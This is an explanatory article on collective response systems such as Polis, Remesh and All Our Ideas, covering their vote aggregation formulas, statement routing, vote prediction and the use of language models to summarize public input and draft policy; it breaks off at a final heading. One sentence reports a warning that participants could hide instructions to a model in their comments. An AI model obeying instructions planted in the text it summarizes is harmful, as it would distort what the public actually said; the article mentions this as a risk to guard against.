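# Collective response systems: Polis, Remesh and AI-assisted deliberation at scale

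## What a collective response system is

A collective response system lets a large group answer an open question together. The person or body running the process, called the convener, sets the question. Participants answer in their own words, vote on one another's answers, and get back a summary of the answers that best represent the group. The best-known examples are All Our Ideas, Polis and Remesh, web tools from the early 2010s. City offices, national governments and the United Nations have used them, and AI companies have since borrowed the method to ask the public how their models should behave.

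The tools address a problem of scale. A thousand people in one meeting cannot all speak and listen at once. If they took turns speaking for three minutes each, they would need fifty hours, and a million people would need about 24 years of forty-hour weeks. Aviv Ovadya (2023), in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems*, also estimates that a million people would need decades for a single issue, so most people affected by a policy never get a meaningful say.

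An opinion poll reaches more people, but the pollster writes the answers as well as the questions. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, describe an older experiment about what people value in a job. Virtually everyone who saw a list of five answers picked one of them, but nearly 60% of those who saw no list gave an answer that wasn't on it. The researchers could not have known from the first group's results that anything was missing. Interviews reveal such answers but don't measure how many people share them. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, similarly complains that polls on AI regulation give only broad indicators of how the public might judge particular proposals.

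### Ovadya's definition

Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, wanted a shared vocabulary for tools that try to combine the open answer with the count. In his definition the system takes two inputs, a group and a prompt. The prompt may be a question or a sentence to complete, such as "The most important challenge in education facing our city is...". Suppose five thousand residents take part. They go through three steps, which may overlap in time:

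1. **Responding.** Any resident may write a statement, usually one to three sentences long.
2. **Evaluating.** Each resident votes on some of the statements, and the software may choose which ones.
3. **Distilling.** The software combines the votes into a summary, for example a list of the statements with the most approval or with the most support across political divides.

The whole process can take five minutes or several weeks. To count as a collective response system, a tool must have three properties, and Ovadya treats each as a yes-or-no matter:

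- **Participant agency:** participants can suggest answers of their own and do not have to choose from a fixed set.
- **Parallel communication:** the process can move forward without everybody hearing everybody else. The software may split people into smaller groups, or estimate how they would have voted on statements they never saw.
- **Representative distillation:** some mechanism turns the individual votes into results that represent the whole group, and participants get to see them.

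He adds four design principles, which are more open to interpretation. The system should be *collective oriented*, serving a group's decision ahead of any individual's. An ordinary recommender system doesn't meet this principle because it tries to give each user what that user wants. The system should also be *prompt oriented*, putting good answers to the question ahead of entertainment, and *deliberation oriented*, helping people understand the choices and each other's views of them, even if that reduces engagement somewhat. Finally, it should be *fair hearing oriented*, giving every statement a real chance to come out as the best.

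Ovadya deliberately leaves "best" open. The best statement could be the one with the most votes or the one with the widest support across opposing groups, and these two rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

### All Our Ideas: choosing between two

Salganik and Levy built All Our Ideas to run what they call a wiki survey, which respondents help to write. All Our Ideas is the simplest of the three tools to use. A participant sees two ideas, picks the better one or clicks "I can't decide", and then gets another pair, for as long as they like. They can add an idea at any point, and once the convener approves it, it appears in later participants' pairs.

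In October 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office used the site to collect ideas for PlaNYC, the city's sustainability plan. The office wrote 25 seed ideas and asked respondents which of two ideas was better for "creating a greener, greater New York City". Over about four months, 1,436 respondents gave 31,893 responses and contributed 464 ideas. The office added 244 of these to the original 25, for a total of 269, and left out the rest as inappropriate or duplicates.

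That many ideas can form 36,046 different pairs, more than the number of responses, and the average respondent judged about 22. So nobody's full ranking is visible in the data. Salganik and Levy first estimate a value $\theta_{j,i}$ for how much respondent $j$ likes idea $i$, borrowing information from other respondents wherever someone's own votes are few. Each idea then gets a score, its estimated chance (out of 100) of beating a randomly chosen rival in the eyes of a randomly chosen respondent:

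$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{100}{J(K-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k\neq i}\Phi(\hat{\theta}_{j,i}-\hat{\theta}_{j,k})$$

Here $J$ is the number of respondents, $K$ is the number of ideas, and $\Phi$ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns a difference in liking into a probability of winning. A score of 50 means that the idea wins as often as it loses. The live website uses a shortcut, $100(w+1)/(w+l+2)$ for an idea with $w$ wins and $l$ losses, so an idea with 30 wins and 10 losses scores about 74. In the New York data the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of about 0.95. One flaw of the shortcut is that a person who votes a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of a person who votes once.

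Respondents had contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. The top idea was a ban on fracking (drilling for gas by fracturing rock) in the city's watershed. Staff told the researchers that they would have written "protect the watershed" without mentioning fracking. Another high-scoring idea, connecting ships in port to the electricity grid so they don't have to idle their engines, was not on the office's seed list.

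Respondents supplied eight of the top ten ideas, but this doesn't quite show that the public did better than the planners. They had supplied 91% of the ideas in the running, so ten ideas drawn at random would have included about nine of theirs. On average, their ideas scored lower than the seeds. The open format gave the city volume and spread, including a few very popular ideas that a closed survey of the 25 seeds could not have found. Because the respondents were not a random sample, the results don't show how popular those ideas were with New Yorkers at large.

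### Polis, Remesh and what followed from them

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that when people choose between pairs of ideas, someone who likes every idea and someone who dislikes every idea can vote identically. Polis avoids this by showing one statement at a time and asking the participant to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can also add statements, but they cannot reply to anyone else's. The software groups people who voted alike and picks out the statements on which the groups agree.

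The best-known use is Taiwan's consultation on UberX, Uber's service with private drivers. It ran through vTaiwan, a process that the government and a network of volunteer programmers called g0v had set up after the mass protests of 2014. *vTaiwan*, a case study by the Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, dates the consultation to August 2015, but the platform's daily records, which Moats and Tseng used in *Sorting a Public?*, show that it began earlier. A moderator entered the first seed statements on 30 June 2015, voting ran from 15 July to 14 August, and 1,737 participants cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements. A public meeting followed on 27 August.

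In the archive.tw (2015) transcript of that meeting, officials, Uber and the taxi firms respond to the results in turn. Audrey Tang, the programmer who presented them and later became Taiwan's digital minister, conceded that some of the six joint recommendations contradicted one another. In a later account, Tang reduced the consensus to three demands on Uber: pay taxes, display registration and provide proof of insurance. The government agreed in May 2016 to ratify the points of consensus, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. In October, the Taipei Times (2016) reported, it published rules for a new class of taxi that passengers book by phone or online.

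Uber's dispute with the government continued. Fortune (2017) reported that the company stopped service in early 2017 under mounting fines and came back two months later through licensed rental-car firms. In May 2019 the transport ministry was still telling it to become a taxi operator, and the Taipei Times (2019) reported that dozens of its drivers protested outside the cabinet's offices. Uber eventually announced that it would work within the government's taxi scheme. Konya and colleagues credit the consultation with leading to new regulations, and the order of events is consistent with that. But at the August 2015 meeting the ministry's speaker had already said the government was working on a higher grade of taxi, so some of this would probably have happened anyway.

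Remesh works more like a very large interview. A moderator sends a prompt, and each participant types one answer. Everyone then votes on a random selection of other people's answers, sometimes agreeing or disagreeing with one and sometimes choosing between two. A few minutes later, the moderator sees the results and decides what to ask next. A typical session lasts about an hour and includes about 30 rounds, according to a paper by Konya and colleagues, whose lead author works at Remesh.

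The UN's mission in Libya, UNSMIL, held its first large digital dialogue on 16 October 2020, with about 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30. The two sides in the civil war signed a ceasefire a week later, on 23 October. There is little evidence that the dialogue and the ceasefire were connected, because UNSMIL said the dialogue was meant to prepare for a separate set of talks with young people. Konya and colleagues nevertheless mention the timing, which suggests a link.

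A second dialogue, with a thousand Libyans in January 2021, is better documented. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) records 76% support for national elections on 24 December that year and 69% for a single interim executive until then. Stephanie Williams, the acting head of the mission, promised to use the results in the peace talks. Within two weeks of the dialogue, she presented both figures to the UN Security Council in *Acting Special Representative of the Secretary General for Libya Stephanie Williams Briefing* (Williams, 2021). It is unknown whether the results changed anybody's position, and Libya did not hold the elections that December.

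### Where the definition draws its line

Ovadya accepts that Reddit satisfies all three properties, since its users write the comments, nobody has to read them all, and up-votes and down-votes produce a ranking that everyone can see. He excludes it because it fails most of the principles, and Konya and colleagues describe how. Voting rewards jokes. Comments that rank high early get more readers and therefore more votes, so a late comment may never be read. Because all votes are pooled into one total, the ranking does not distinguish comments that both sides of a dispute like from comments that only the larger side likes.

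The principles are therefore the main difference between Polis and Reddit, and a system can follow them to a greater or lesser degree. Ovadya accepts that a system may show some statements more often than others, and says that Polis does. Moderators also influence whose statements are put to a vote. Moats and Tseng found that the moderator of the Uber consultation deleted four long statements accusing the government of failing to enforce its own laws. A shorter version, probably written by the moderator, said that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens need not give their opinions on the matter. It received more negative votes than any other statement. The people who wrote the originals might fairly say that the group never voted on what they had said.

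Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls involve fewer people than collective response systems and take much more of their time. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, organisers survey a random sample and invite its members to a weekend of briefing papers, moderated small groups and sessions with experts. Then they run the survey again. The change in the answers is an estimate of how public opinion would move if people knew more. A citizens' assembly brings together around 100 people, chosen by lottery to mirror the population, for five to thirty days. They learn about the issue, question experts and affected groups, argue, and write recommendations that a majority can support.

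Konya and colleagues see a trade-off between scale and richness. A jury of about ten can talk face to face until everyone has heard everyone, an assembly of a hundred can come close to that, and a collective response system can include ten thousand people who never meet. Ovadya is a little inconsistent about which processes qualify. He suggests that deliberative polls arguably fail the first principle because they track changes in individual minds and produce no collective conclusion, but he also says that some processes from assemblies and deliberative polls may meet his criteria.

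Ovadya warns that a single round brings out "gut opinions, not considered judgments", and he calls the resources and depth of slower methods crucial for decisions of real importance. Further rounds help somewhat. In a *collective dialogue*, the convener bases each prompt on the previous results, so residents who have named their city's worst problem in education then propose solutions. But more rounds do not by themselves provide experts or paid time to think, and Ovadya would rather combine the two approaches, with an assembly using a collective response system to hear from the wider public. Taiwan's organisers did something similar on a small scale when they used the Polis results to help set the agenda for a meeting on 27 August, where the ministries, Uber and the taxi firms debated in person.

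## How Polis and Remesh find agreement from incomplete votes

Polis and Remesh both store votes in a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most of the table stays empty. In Taiwan's Uber consultation, votes filled only 14% of the cells. To report what the whole group agrees on, both tools have to deal with the empty cells, and they do this differently.

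Votes are missing partly because people take part only briefly. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the voting records of 119 Polis conversations. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session, the median session lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants returned for a second one. The true share may be higher, because Polis recognises people by a browser cookie and counts anyone who has deleted it as a new participant. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements where the convener offered few, but on 15% in open-ended conversations, which took in many more statements from participants.

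### From votes to opinion groups

Polis first replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*). Someone who has voted on 10 of 200 statements is therefore given the average vote on the other 190.

Each participant is now represented by a list of numbers, one per statement. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the list to two numbers, which serve as coordinates on a map. The first axis is the combination of statements on which participants differ most, and the second captures as much as possible of the differences that remain. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example from the late 1970s, when Jean-François Steiner asked people to rate how much they liked each of 200 to 300 words. PCA found an axis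 that ran from duty to pleasure, although no question had mentioned that contrast. Disagreements that don't line up with the two axes mostly disappear from the map.

Polis then looks for groups on the map with a method called k-means clustering. The software places centres on the map and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its participants, assigns everybody again, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It does this for two, three, four and five groups and reports one of the results.

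Except in very small conversations, Polis forms groups using only the votes of people who have voted at least seven times or on every available statement. At least a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session, so many of them probably had no influence on the groups.

Polis repeats the calculation throughout the conversation as votes arrive. Each time it starts from the previous axes, centres and number of groups, so the final groups depend on the order in which votes arrived as well as on the votes themselves. Gelauff reports that Polis's developers defended the approach in a 2021 paper by pointing out that a matrix to which participants keep adding statements is bound to be sparse.

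### Group-aware consensus

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, use the word *bridging* for whatever increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. Software cannot observe trust directly, so Polis measures something simpler: whether groups that vote differently in general agree on a particular statement. It takes the share of each group that agrees, counting only the members who voted on the statement, and multiplies the shares together. For statement $i$ and $G$ groups, the group-aware consensus is

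$$C_i = p_{1,i}\times p_{2,i}\times\dots\times p_{G,i}$$

Suppose group A has 80 people, group B has 20, and everyone votes. Statement X wins 90% of A and 20% of B, which is 76 people in all. Statement Y wins 70% of each group, or 70 people. A majority count ranks X first. Polis scores X at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and Y at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it ranks Y first. Polis also identifies statements that distinguish one group from the rest, and X would be a good candidate because members of A are 4.5 times as likely to agree with it as members of B.

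The score depends heavily on the number of groups. A statement with 70% agreement in every group scores 0.49 if there are two groups and 0.17 if there are five. Someone comparing two such conversations could correct for this by taking the square root of the first score and the fifth root of the second, which gives 70% for both. But the number of groups can also change the ranking within one conversation, and this correction doesn't fix that. For example, a statement Z that 90% of A and 50% of B agree with scores 0.45 and loses narrowly to Y. If the software splits A into two halves that vote identically on both statements, Z beats Y by 0.41 to 0.34, even though no votes have changed.

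The number of groups Polis reports depends partly on how the software calculates it, as well as on how participants vote. The software always chooses at least two groups, however much people agree. Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number, 85 had two groups, 20 had three, six had four and three had five. He then clustered the final votes under the same rules, but without the history of earlier calculations. His count matched Polis's in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine.

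Gelauff claims only that the new group counts are different, not that they are better. He also tried and failed to reproduce the groups' membership from the published data. He advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes, which seems sensible because reports and news stories often lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public. In the 42 conversations where the counts differed, the recalculated groups would also have changed how many shares go into every consensus score.

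### Which statements people see

Because most people vote on only some of the statements, the choice of the next statement also affects the results. Polis draws it at random but gives some statements better odds. For a statement with $A$ agreements, $P$ passes and $S$ votes in total (passes included), Gelauff extracted this formula from the source code:

$$a=\frac{A+1}{S+2},\qquad p=\frac{P+1}{S+2}$$

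$$\text{priority}=\left[(1-p)(E+1)\,a\,\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

$E$ is the statement's distance from the centre of the map, so statements that separate the groups get more exposure. The last factor favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen.

Disagreement greatly lowers a statement's priority. For example, two statements might each have ten votes, no passes and the same $E$, but everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second. They differ only in $a$, which is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. The formula squares this 11-fold difference, so the first statement's priority is 121 times the second's. After 30 unanimous votes on each, the ratio is 961 to 1. Early passes lower priority even more. If $E$ stays at zero, a new statement has a priority of about 5.1, and five passes in a row reduce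 it to 0.01.

Under the formula, an unpopular statement collects fewer votes, so the estimate of its support stays rough. The formula doesn't directly change the percentage who agree, since later participants can still vote either way, but people who would like the statement may never see it if they arrive late. This is hard to reconcile with Ovadya's fair hearing principle.

The formula took effect in January 2018. Before then, every statement had the same chance of appearing, so the 121-to-1 ratio did not affect the Uber consultation of 2015. A bug made the odds equal again from March 2025 until July 2026, when the formula came back into use. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment. In his data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. A comparison with conversations from the bug period could show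 how much of that comes from routing.

Remesh avoids this problem because it picks statements uniformly at random, according to Konya and colleagues. But it therefore collects as many votes on statements with no prospect of wide support as on more promising ones.

### How Remesh predicts missing votes

Where Polis fills a gap with an average, Remesh tries to predict how that particular person would have voted. This is elicitation inference. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, introduced a model for it called STUMP, which learns from the wording of the statements as well as from the votes. A language model turns the text of statement $j$ into a list of numbers $e_j$. STUMP learns a second list $u_i$ for each participant $i$, and a matrix $W$ that converts the text numbers into ones comparable with $u_i$. In the simplified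 version that Lequeu and colleagues tested, the predicted chance of agreement is

$$\hat{v}_{ij}=\sigma\left(u_i\cdot W^{\top}e_j\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If people who liked one statement about bus fares also liked another, the model can guess that they will like a third with a similar meaning, even if hardly anyone has voted on it. The 2022 paper's main result is that the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as the numbers of participants and statements grow.

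Revel and Pénigaud report that the model predicts votes with 75 to 80% accuracy. Whether that is good depends on how one-sided the votes are. If 75% of them are "agree", a program that always guesses "agree" is right 75% of the time without using any information about individual participants.

Text models can also mistake similar wording for similar opinions. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) used GPT-4o to write two versions of each of a set of participants' opinions. One kept the wording similar but reversed the position, and the other kept the position but changed the wording. They then tested which version four widely used text models rated as closer to the original. The best model rated the version with the same position as closer 48% of the time, which is about chance, and the worst did so 6% of the time. STUMP is less exposed to this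 problem because $W$ is learned from votes, and Blair and colleagues found that a similar conversion works very well when trained on votes about the same topic.

A larger concern is that prediction errors may distort the totals. If the errors were random, many would cancel out in a group's average. Lequeu and colleagues tested several prediction methods, including their version of STUMP, on 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh and the French platform Make.org, where one of the authors works. They hid some of the votes and compared the predictions with the real ones. They also measured the error in estimated approval for whichever group had the largest error on each statement. In the three consultations with suitable demographic data, even the best method's estimate for that group was off by an average of 21.7 percentage points. Some of this is probably noise, since the hidden votes were only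 15% of the total and had to be divided among groups and statements. Still, an error anywhere near that size could make a divisive statement seem to unite people.

The method that predicted individual votes most accurately ranked only sixth at preserving the groups' approval rates. STUMP offered the best compromise, since it was slightly less accurate than the leader but distorted those rates much less. Lequeu and colleagues also qualify the 2022 paper's finding that accuracy did not improve beyond five votes per person. When they gave agreements and disagreements equal weight in the accuracy score, it kept rising with more votes, and the distortion of group approval kept falling. This gives conveners a reason to ask for more than five votes per person if participants have the patience.

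### Groups chosen in advance

With the matrix complete, Remesh can report how every demographic group would vote on every statement. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used this to rank the public's suggestions for AI policies. Their rule, max-min bridging, scores a statement by its lowest support in any group. If $a_{ij}$ is the support for statement $i$ in group $j$, the score is

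$$b_i=\min(a_{i1},a_{i2},\dots,a_{iN})$$

If A and B were demographic groups, X would score 20% and Y 70%, so Y would win here too. A statement with 70% support in every group scores 70% whether there are two groups or five, whereas its Polis score would change with the number of groups.

Max-min can also produce odd results. Revel and Pénigaud compare a statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve with one that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve. The second wins, 30 to 10, although most people in both parties reject it. In a more extreme case, each party has 100 members who agree among themselves on everything and with the other party on nothing, except that one Democrat and one Republican share a view on a couple of issues. Max-min would identify those issues as common ground with the support of only two people in 200. A convener can avoid this by also requiring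 a minimum level of support.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores the size of the groups and depends entirely on the least agreeable one. They propose a more flexible version, in which $s_j$ is group $j$'s share of the population:

$$R_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i-a_{ij})}\,s_j^{\beta}\,a_{ij}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i-a_{ij})}\,s_j^{\beta}}$$

This is a weighted average of the groups' support. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to groups that like the statement least, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to big groups. With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, it equals overall support, and X beats Y by 76 to 70. If $\beta$ stays at 1 and $\alpha$ rises, Y overtakes X at about $\alpha=0.67$. Choosing $\alpha$ means judging how much a reluctant minority ought to count, which data can't determine. Konya and colleagues leave the question open.

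### Which minorities each method misses

Polis can miss a small group of people who differ from otherwise like-minded voters on only one issue. Suppose ten wheelchair users object to a plan for cobbled streets but vote like a larger group on everything else. Polis will probably put them in that group, and if it has 100 members including them, its support for the plan can still be 90%. A convener who had asked participants about disability could see the objection in a table of votes by demographic group.

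Grouping people by demographics misses those who share an opinion but none of the characteristics that the convener recorded. If 15% of every age group, gender and party object to a plan for the same reason, the plan's lowest support in any group is 85%, and the ranking doesn't show their shared objection. Polis could find these people if they also vote differently from others on enough statements to form a group.

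Combining small demographic groups can also hide their opposition. When Konya and colleagues measured support for their finished policies, they wanted at least 100 people in each group, so they divided race into White, Black and other. A policy that most Asian Americans opposed could have had majority support in the "other" category.

Fixed groups make most sense where everyone knows the main divide beforehand. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case, a dialogue that brought together Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Where the divide is unclear, a convener learns more from groups that emerge from the votes.

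Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network formerly called Twitter, does without separate groups. Users write notes on posts and rate one another's notes, and the software models user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$v_{un}=m+i_u+i_n+f_uf_n$$

Here $m$ is a constant and $i_u$ reflects how generously the user rates notes. The product $f_uf_n$ is large when the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The term $i_n$ is the approval that a shared viewpoint cannot explain, and the system selects notes with a high $i_n$. This method does not require choosing a number of groups, but Revel and Pénigaud suspect that the fitting procedure produces polarised viewpoints even where the ratings contain no such divide. If they are right, the system has much the same flaw as a Polis conversation that cannot have fewer than two groups.

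### Choosing a list that represents everyone

Polis's consensus score and max-min bridging are both used to find individual statements that all groups can accept. A convener might instead prefer a short list in which every sizeable group finds something it supports. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern and colleagues (2022) study how to choose such a list when people have voted on only some of the statements.

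They start from a standard called justified representation. If $n$ people share a list of $k$ statements, any $n/k$ of them who all agree with some statement have a claim to a place on the list. With 100 people and five statements, $n/k$ is 20, the size of group B. A list of the five most popular statements could consist entirely of A's favourites. Justified representation requires that at least one member of B agree with at least one statement on the list. This guarantee is weak because including X, which four members of B agree with, would satisfy it.

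A stricter version, extended justified representation, requires more representation for larger groups. If a group of at least $\ell n/k$ people all agree with the same $\ell$ statements, at least one member must agree with at least $\ell$ statements on the list. Group A is large enough for $\ell=4$.

Halpern and colleagues use earlier votes to choose each person's next question. This reduces the number of questions but makes the guarantee approximate. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025) explains that a group must be larger by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ before it has a claim. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the threshold of 20 people becomes 22. Polis's routing also responds to earlier votes, but it has no such guarantee. Remesh moves partway toward one by showing the moderator a small set of answers that includes, for each participant, at least one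 they prefer to nearly all the others.

There is some evidence that participants notice the difference. In a 2024 master's thesis at MIT, Naveen Venkat ran a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, comparing Polis's summary with summaries from two other algorithms. One drew on computational social choice, the field of Halpern's work, and the other on formal models of argument. Gelauff reports that people felt better represented by the social-choice summary than by Polis's. The trial fairly tests how a summary comes across to participants, but people can feel well represented by a summary that misreports what everyone else thinks.

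## How language models summarize public input and draft rules from it

After voting ends, someone has to turn hundreds of statements and thousands of votes into a report that a mayor can use. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) estimate that this takes dozens of hours per conversation. The researchers, from the Computational Democracy Project and the AI company Anthropic, tested whether Anthropic's model Claude could do some of this work. Most of their data came from Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 of 65,000 residents used Polis in 2018 to discuss how to improve the area.

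In collective response systems, language models summarize what people wrote, draft new statements or rules, and predict how people would vote on ones they haven't seen.

### Summarizing

The model receives the statements, usually with each opinion group's votes, and writes a summary of a few paragraphs. Claude's summaries of the Bowling Green conversation broadly matched the analysts' own reading. But Claude wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which could mean that its members doubted there was a crisis or opposed some remedy for it. Small and colleagues suggest showing summaries to the participants for correction, and asking a model to score how well the summary covers each comment so that an analyst can look at the worst-covered ones.

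A much larger test, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), introduced the DeliberationBank dataset. For each of ten questions, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, and five models produced 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy.

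The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to imitate these ratings and used it to score 18 language models. Their average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the models make poor use of larger inputs, though it's also possible that the first hundred people had already made most of the points.

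For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, for which the gaps averaged 0.03 and 0.04. Random groups of the same size showed almost no gap. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%. Some people who said their view differed from the majority's had written ordinary things, such as that they needed more data to judge the tariffs.

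A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference between the best and the worst model. But these scores come from DeliberationJudge, whose correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48, and it may give lower scores for unusual opinions. A short summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will also cover rare views less fully, and a convener may want that. The averages don't show how often summaries omitted a view entirely.

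General-purpose models did worse as judges. The best correlated at about 0.20 with the human ratings, averaged over the four qualities. This makes it hard to rely on a model to check how well a summary covers each comment, at least without training it on human ratings first. A simpler safeguard is to make the model cite the statements behind each claim, so readers can check them. Beth Noveck, who teaches public servants how to consult the public, argues for this kind of traceability in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026). She also argues for giving people a way to contest how a summary represents them.

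### Drafting

A model can also use the same material to draft statements that nobody in the group wrote. Small and colleagues gave Claude its own summary of the Bowling Green discussion and asked for statements that everyone might support. One was that residents all want "a safe, supportive and thriving community", whatever their disagreements. Nobody voted on these drafts, so their support is unknown, but the city would learn very little from that one even if everyone agreed with it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, got similarly bland statements when they asked GPT-4o for opinions on abortion. Some early drafts stated only that the subject was sensitive, and the researchers built a filter to catch them. They also warn that participants could hide instructions to the model in their comments.

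Language models can draft well. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues in which participants preferred an AI system's group statements to those of human mediators. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a simulated debate among software agents, each representing a lawmaker. The resulting statements reflected a wider range of views than the parties' official communications did, but mostly for parties of the left and center.

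If participants vote on drafts, the convener must also decide when to tell them that a model wrote some of the statements. Knowing this would probably change how people vote, but hiding it would be dishonest. Small and colleagues propose announcing at the start that some statements come from a model and identifying them only after people have voted.

### Predicting

A language model can use a person's earlier votes or written answers to estimate the chance that they would agree with a new statement. Small and colleagues found that a model with no special training was almost perfectly calibrated. When it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time.

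A well-calibrated model can still miss a minority that consistently disagrees. Suppose the model gives each of 100 people a 90% chance of agreeing with each of ten statements, and 90 people do agree each time. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated even if the same ten people disagree with all ten statements. Small and colleagues worry most about groups whose opinions don't fit a familiar ideological pattern. Models can pick up some departures from party lines. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, specially trained models were right 70–77% of the time when predicting which of two policies a person preferred, which was better than a rule that assumed people always side with their party.

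*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) lists putting a margin of error on totals that include predicted votes as an unsolved problem. Without one, a reader can't tell whether 62% support might really be 50%. Small and colleagues accept using predictions to fill gaps in the vote matrix, but reject replacing participants with simulations, for reasons of ethics and accuracy. Goldberg and colleagues think simulations might make a process more representative but could also undermine its legitimacy, and they ask whether it's possible to get the benefit without the harm.

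### From a dialogue to a policy

In May 2023 OpenAI announced grants for democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten received $100,000 each. One of the ten was Collective Dialogues, the project in which Konya and colleagues ranked the public's suggestions by their lowest support in any demographic group. The ranking was one step in a process with five stages:

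1. **Learning public views.** Between 250 and 300 Americans read about an issue on Remesh, answer prompts and vote on one another's answers.
2. **Drafting.** GPT-4 turns the highest-ranked answers into 30 to 40 policy clauses. Staff choose 7 to 15 of them.
3. **Expert revision.** Specialists, whom the staff find through personal contacts, suggest corrections.
4. **Public revision.** Another 250 to 300 people say what worries them about the policy and give reasons for and against it. Staff revise the text and collect the most popular reasons on each side.
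5. **Final vote.** A thousand people read the policy and the reasons, then vote on each clause and on the whole.

To help staff choose clauses, GPT-4 finds the public answer that best supports each one and rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the answer implies the clause. The software multiplies this rating by the answer's support in its least supportive group. In one example, the clause was that the AI should provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. It was based on a narrower answer, that the AI should prioritize reputable sources if a user clearly meant to make a health decision, and should stress the importance of seeing a professional. GPT-4 had dropped the condition and the advice about seeing a professional, and had added the links and studies. It still rated the match at 0.8, and the answer's support was 0.6, so the clause scored 0.48. The score would not have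 revealed these changes, but staff could catch them because they saw each clause beside its source.

In the expert stage, doctors wanted the medical policy to say which sources to trust most, so staff added a ranking that runs from medical societies' guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. In the final vote, 64% supported that clause, the second-lowest support for any clause in the policy.

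Konya and colleagues ran the process on three topics, taking about two weeks for each:

| Topic | Participants | Cost of recruiting them | Overall support | Lowest support in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

The costs cover only the participants, so the staff's work comes on top.

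The final voters saw only one policy, so their votes show that most people found it acceptable, but not whether they would have preferred another. A policy that OpenAI's staff or GPT-4 wrote without public input might also have won 75%. Konya and colleagues could have tested this by giving half of the thousand voters such a policy. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the first four stages contributed.

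Some of the support may also come from how the votes were held and who took part. Approval of each policy rose after people had voted on its clauses one by one. Konya and colleagues take this as a sign of deliberation, but someone who has just approved ten clauses may find it awkward to reject the whole policy. OpenAI reports that people the teams recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI and that optimists were generally more supportive. A clause on regular updates as AI develops appeared in all three policies and averaged 85% support, but it gives no guidance on how an assistant should answer a question.

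The vaccine policy tells the AI to acknowledge possible harms from vaccines and to trust medical journals over drug companies when they conflict. Among Democrats, 87% supported it, as did 72% of Republicans.

OpenAI drew other lessons from the ten projects. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, though some of this could be chance, since each session had only a few hundred people. Most teams had serious trouble recruiting people with little internet access. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organization, found that speech recognition software worked poorly in Tagalog and two other local languages. Some participants were nervous about AI's role in writing policy, but the Collective Dialogues team found that the public saw its process as trustworthy and legitimate. That process combined AI drafting with human steps such as a final vote.

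### Several positions instead of one

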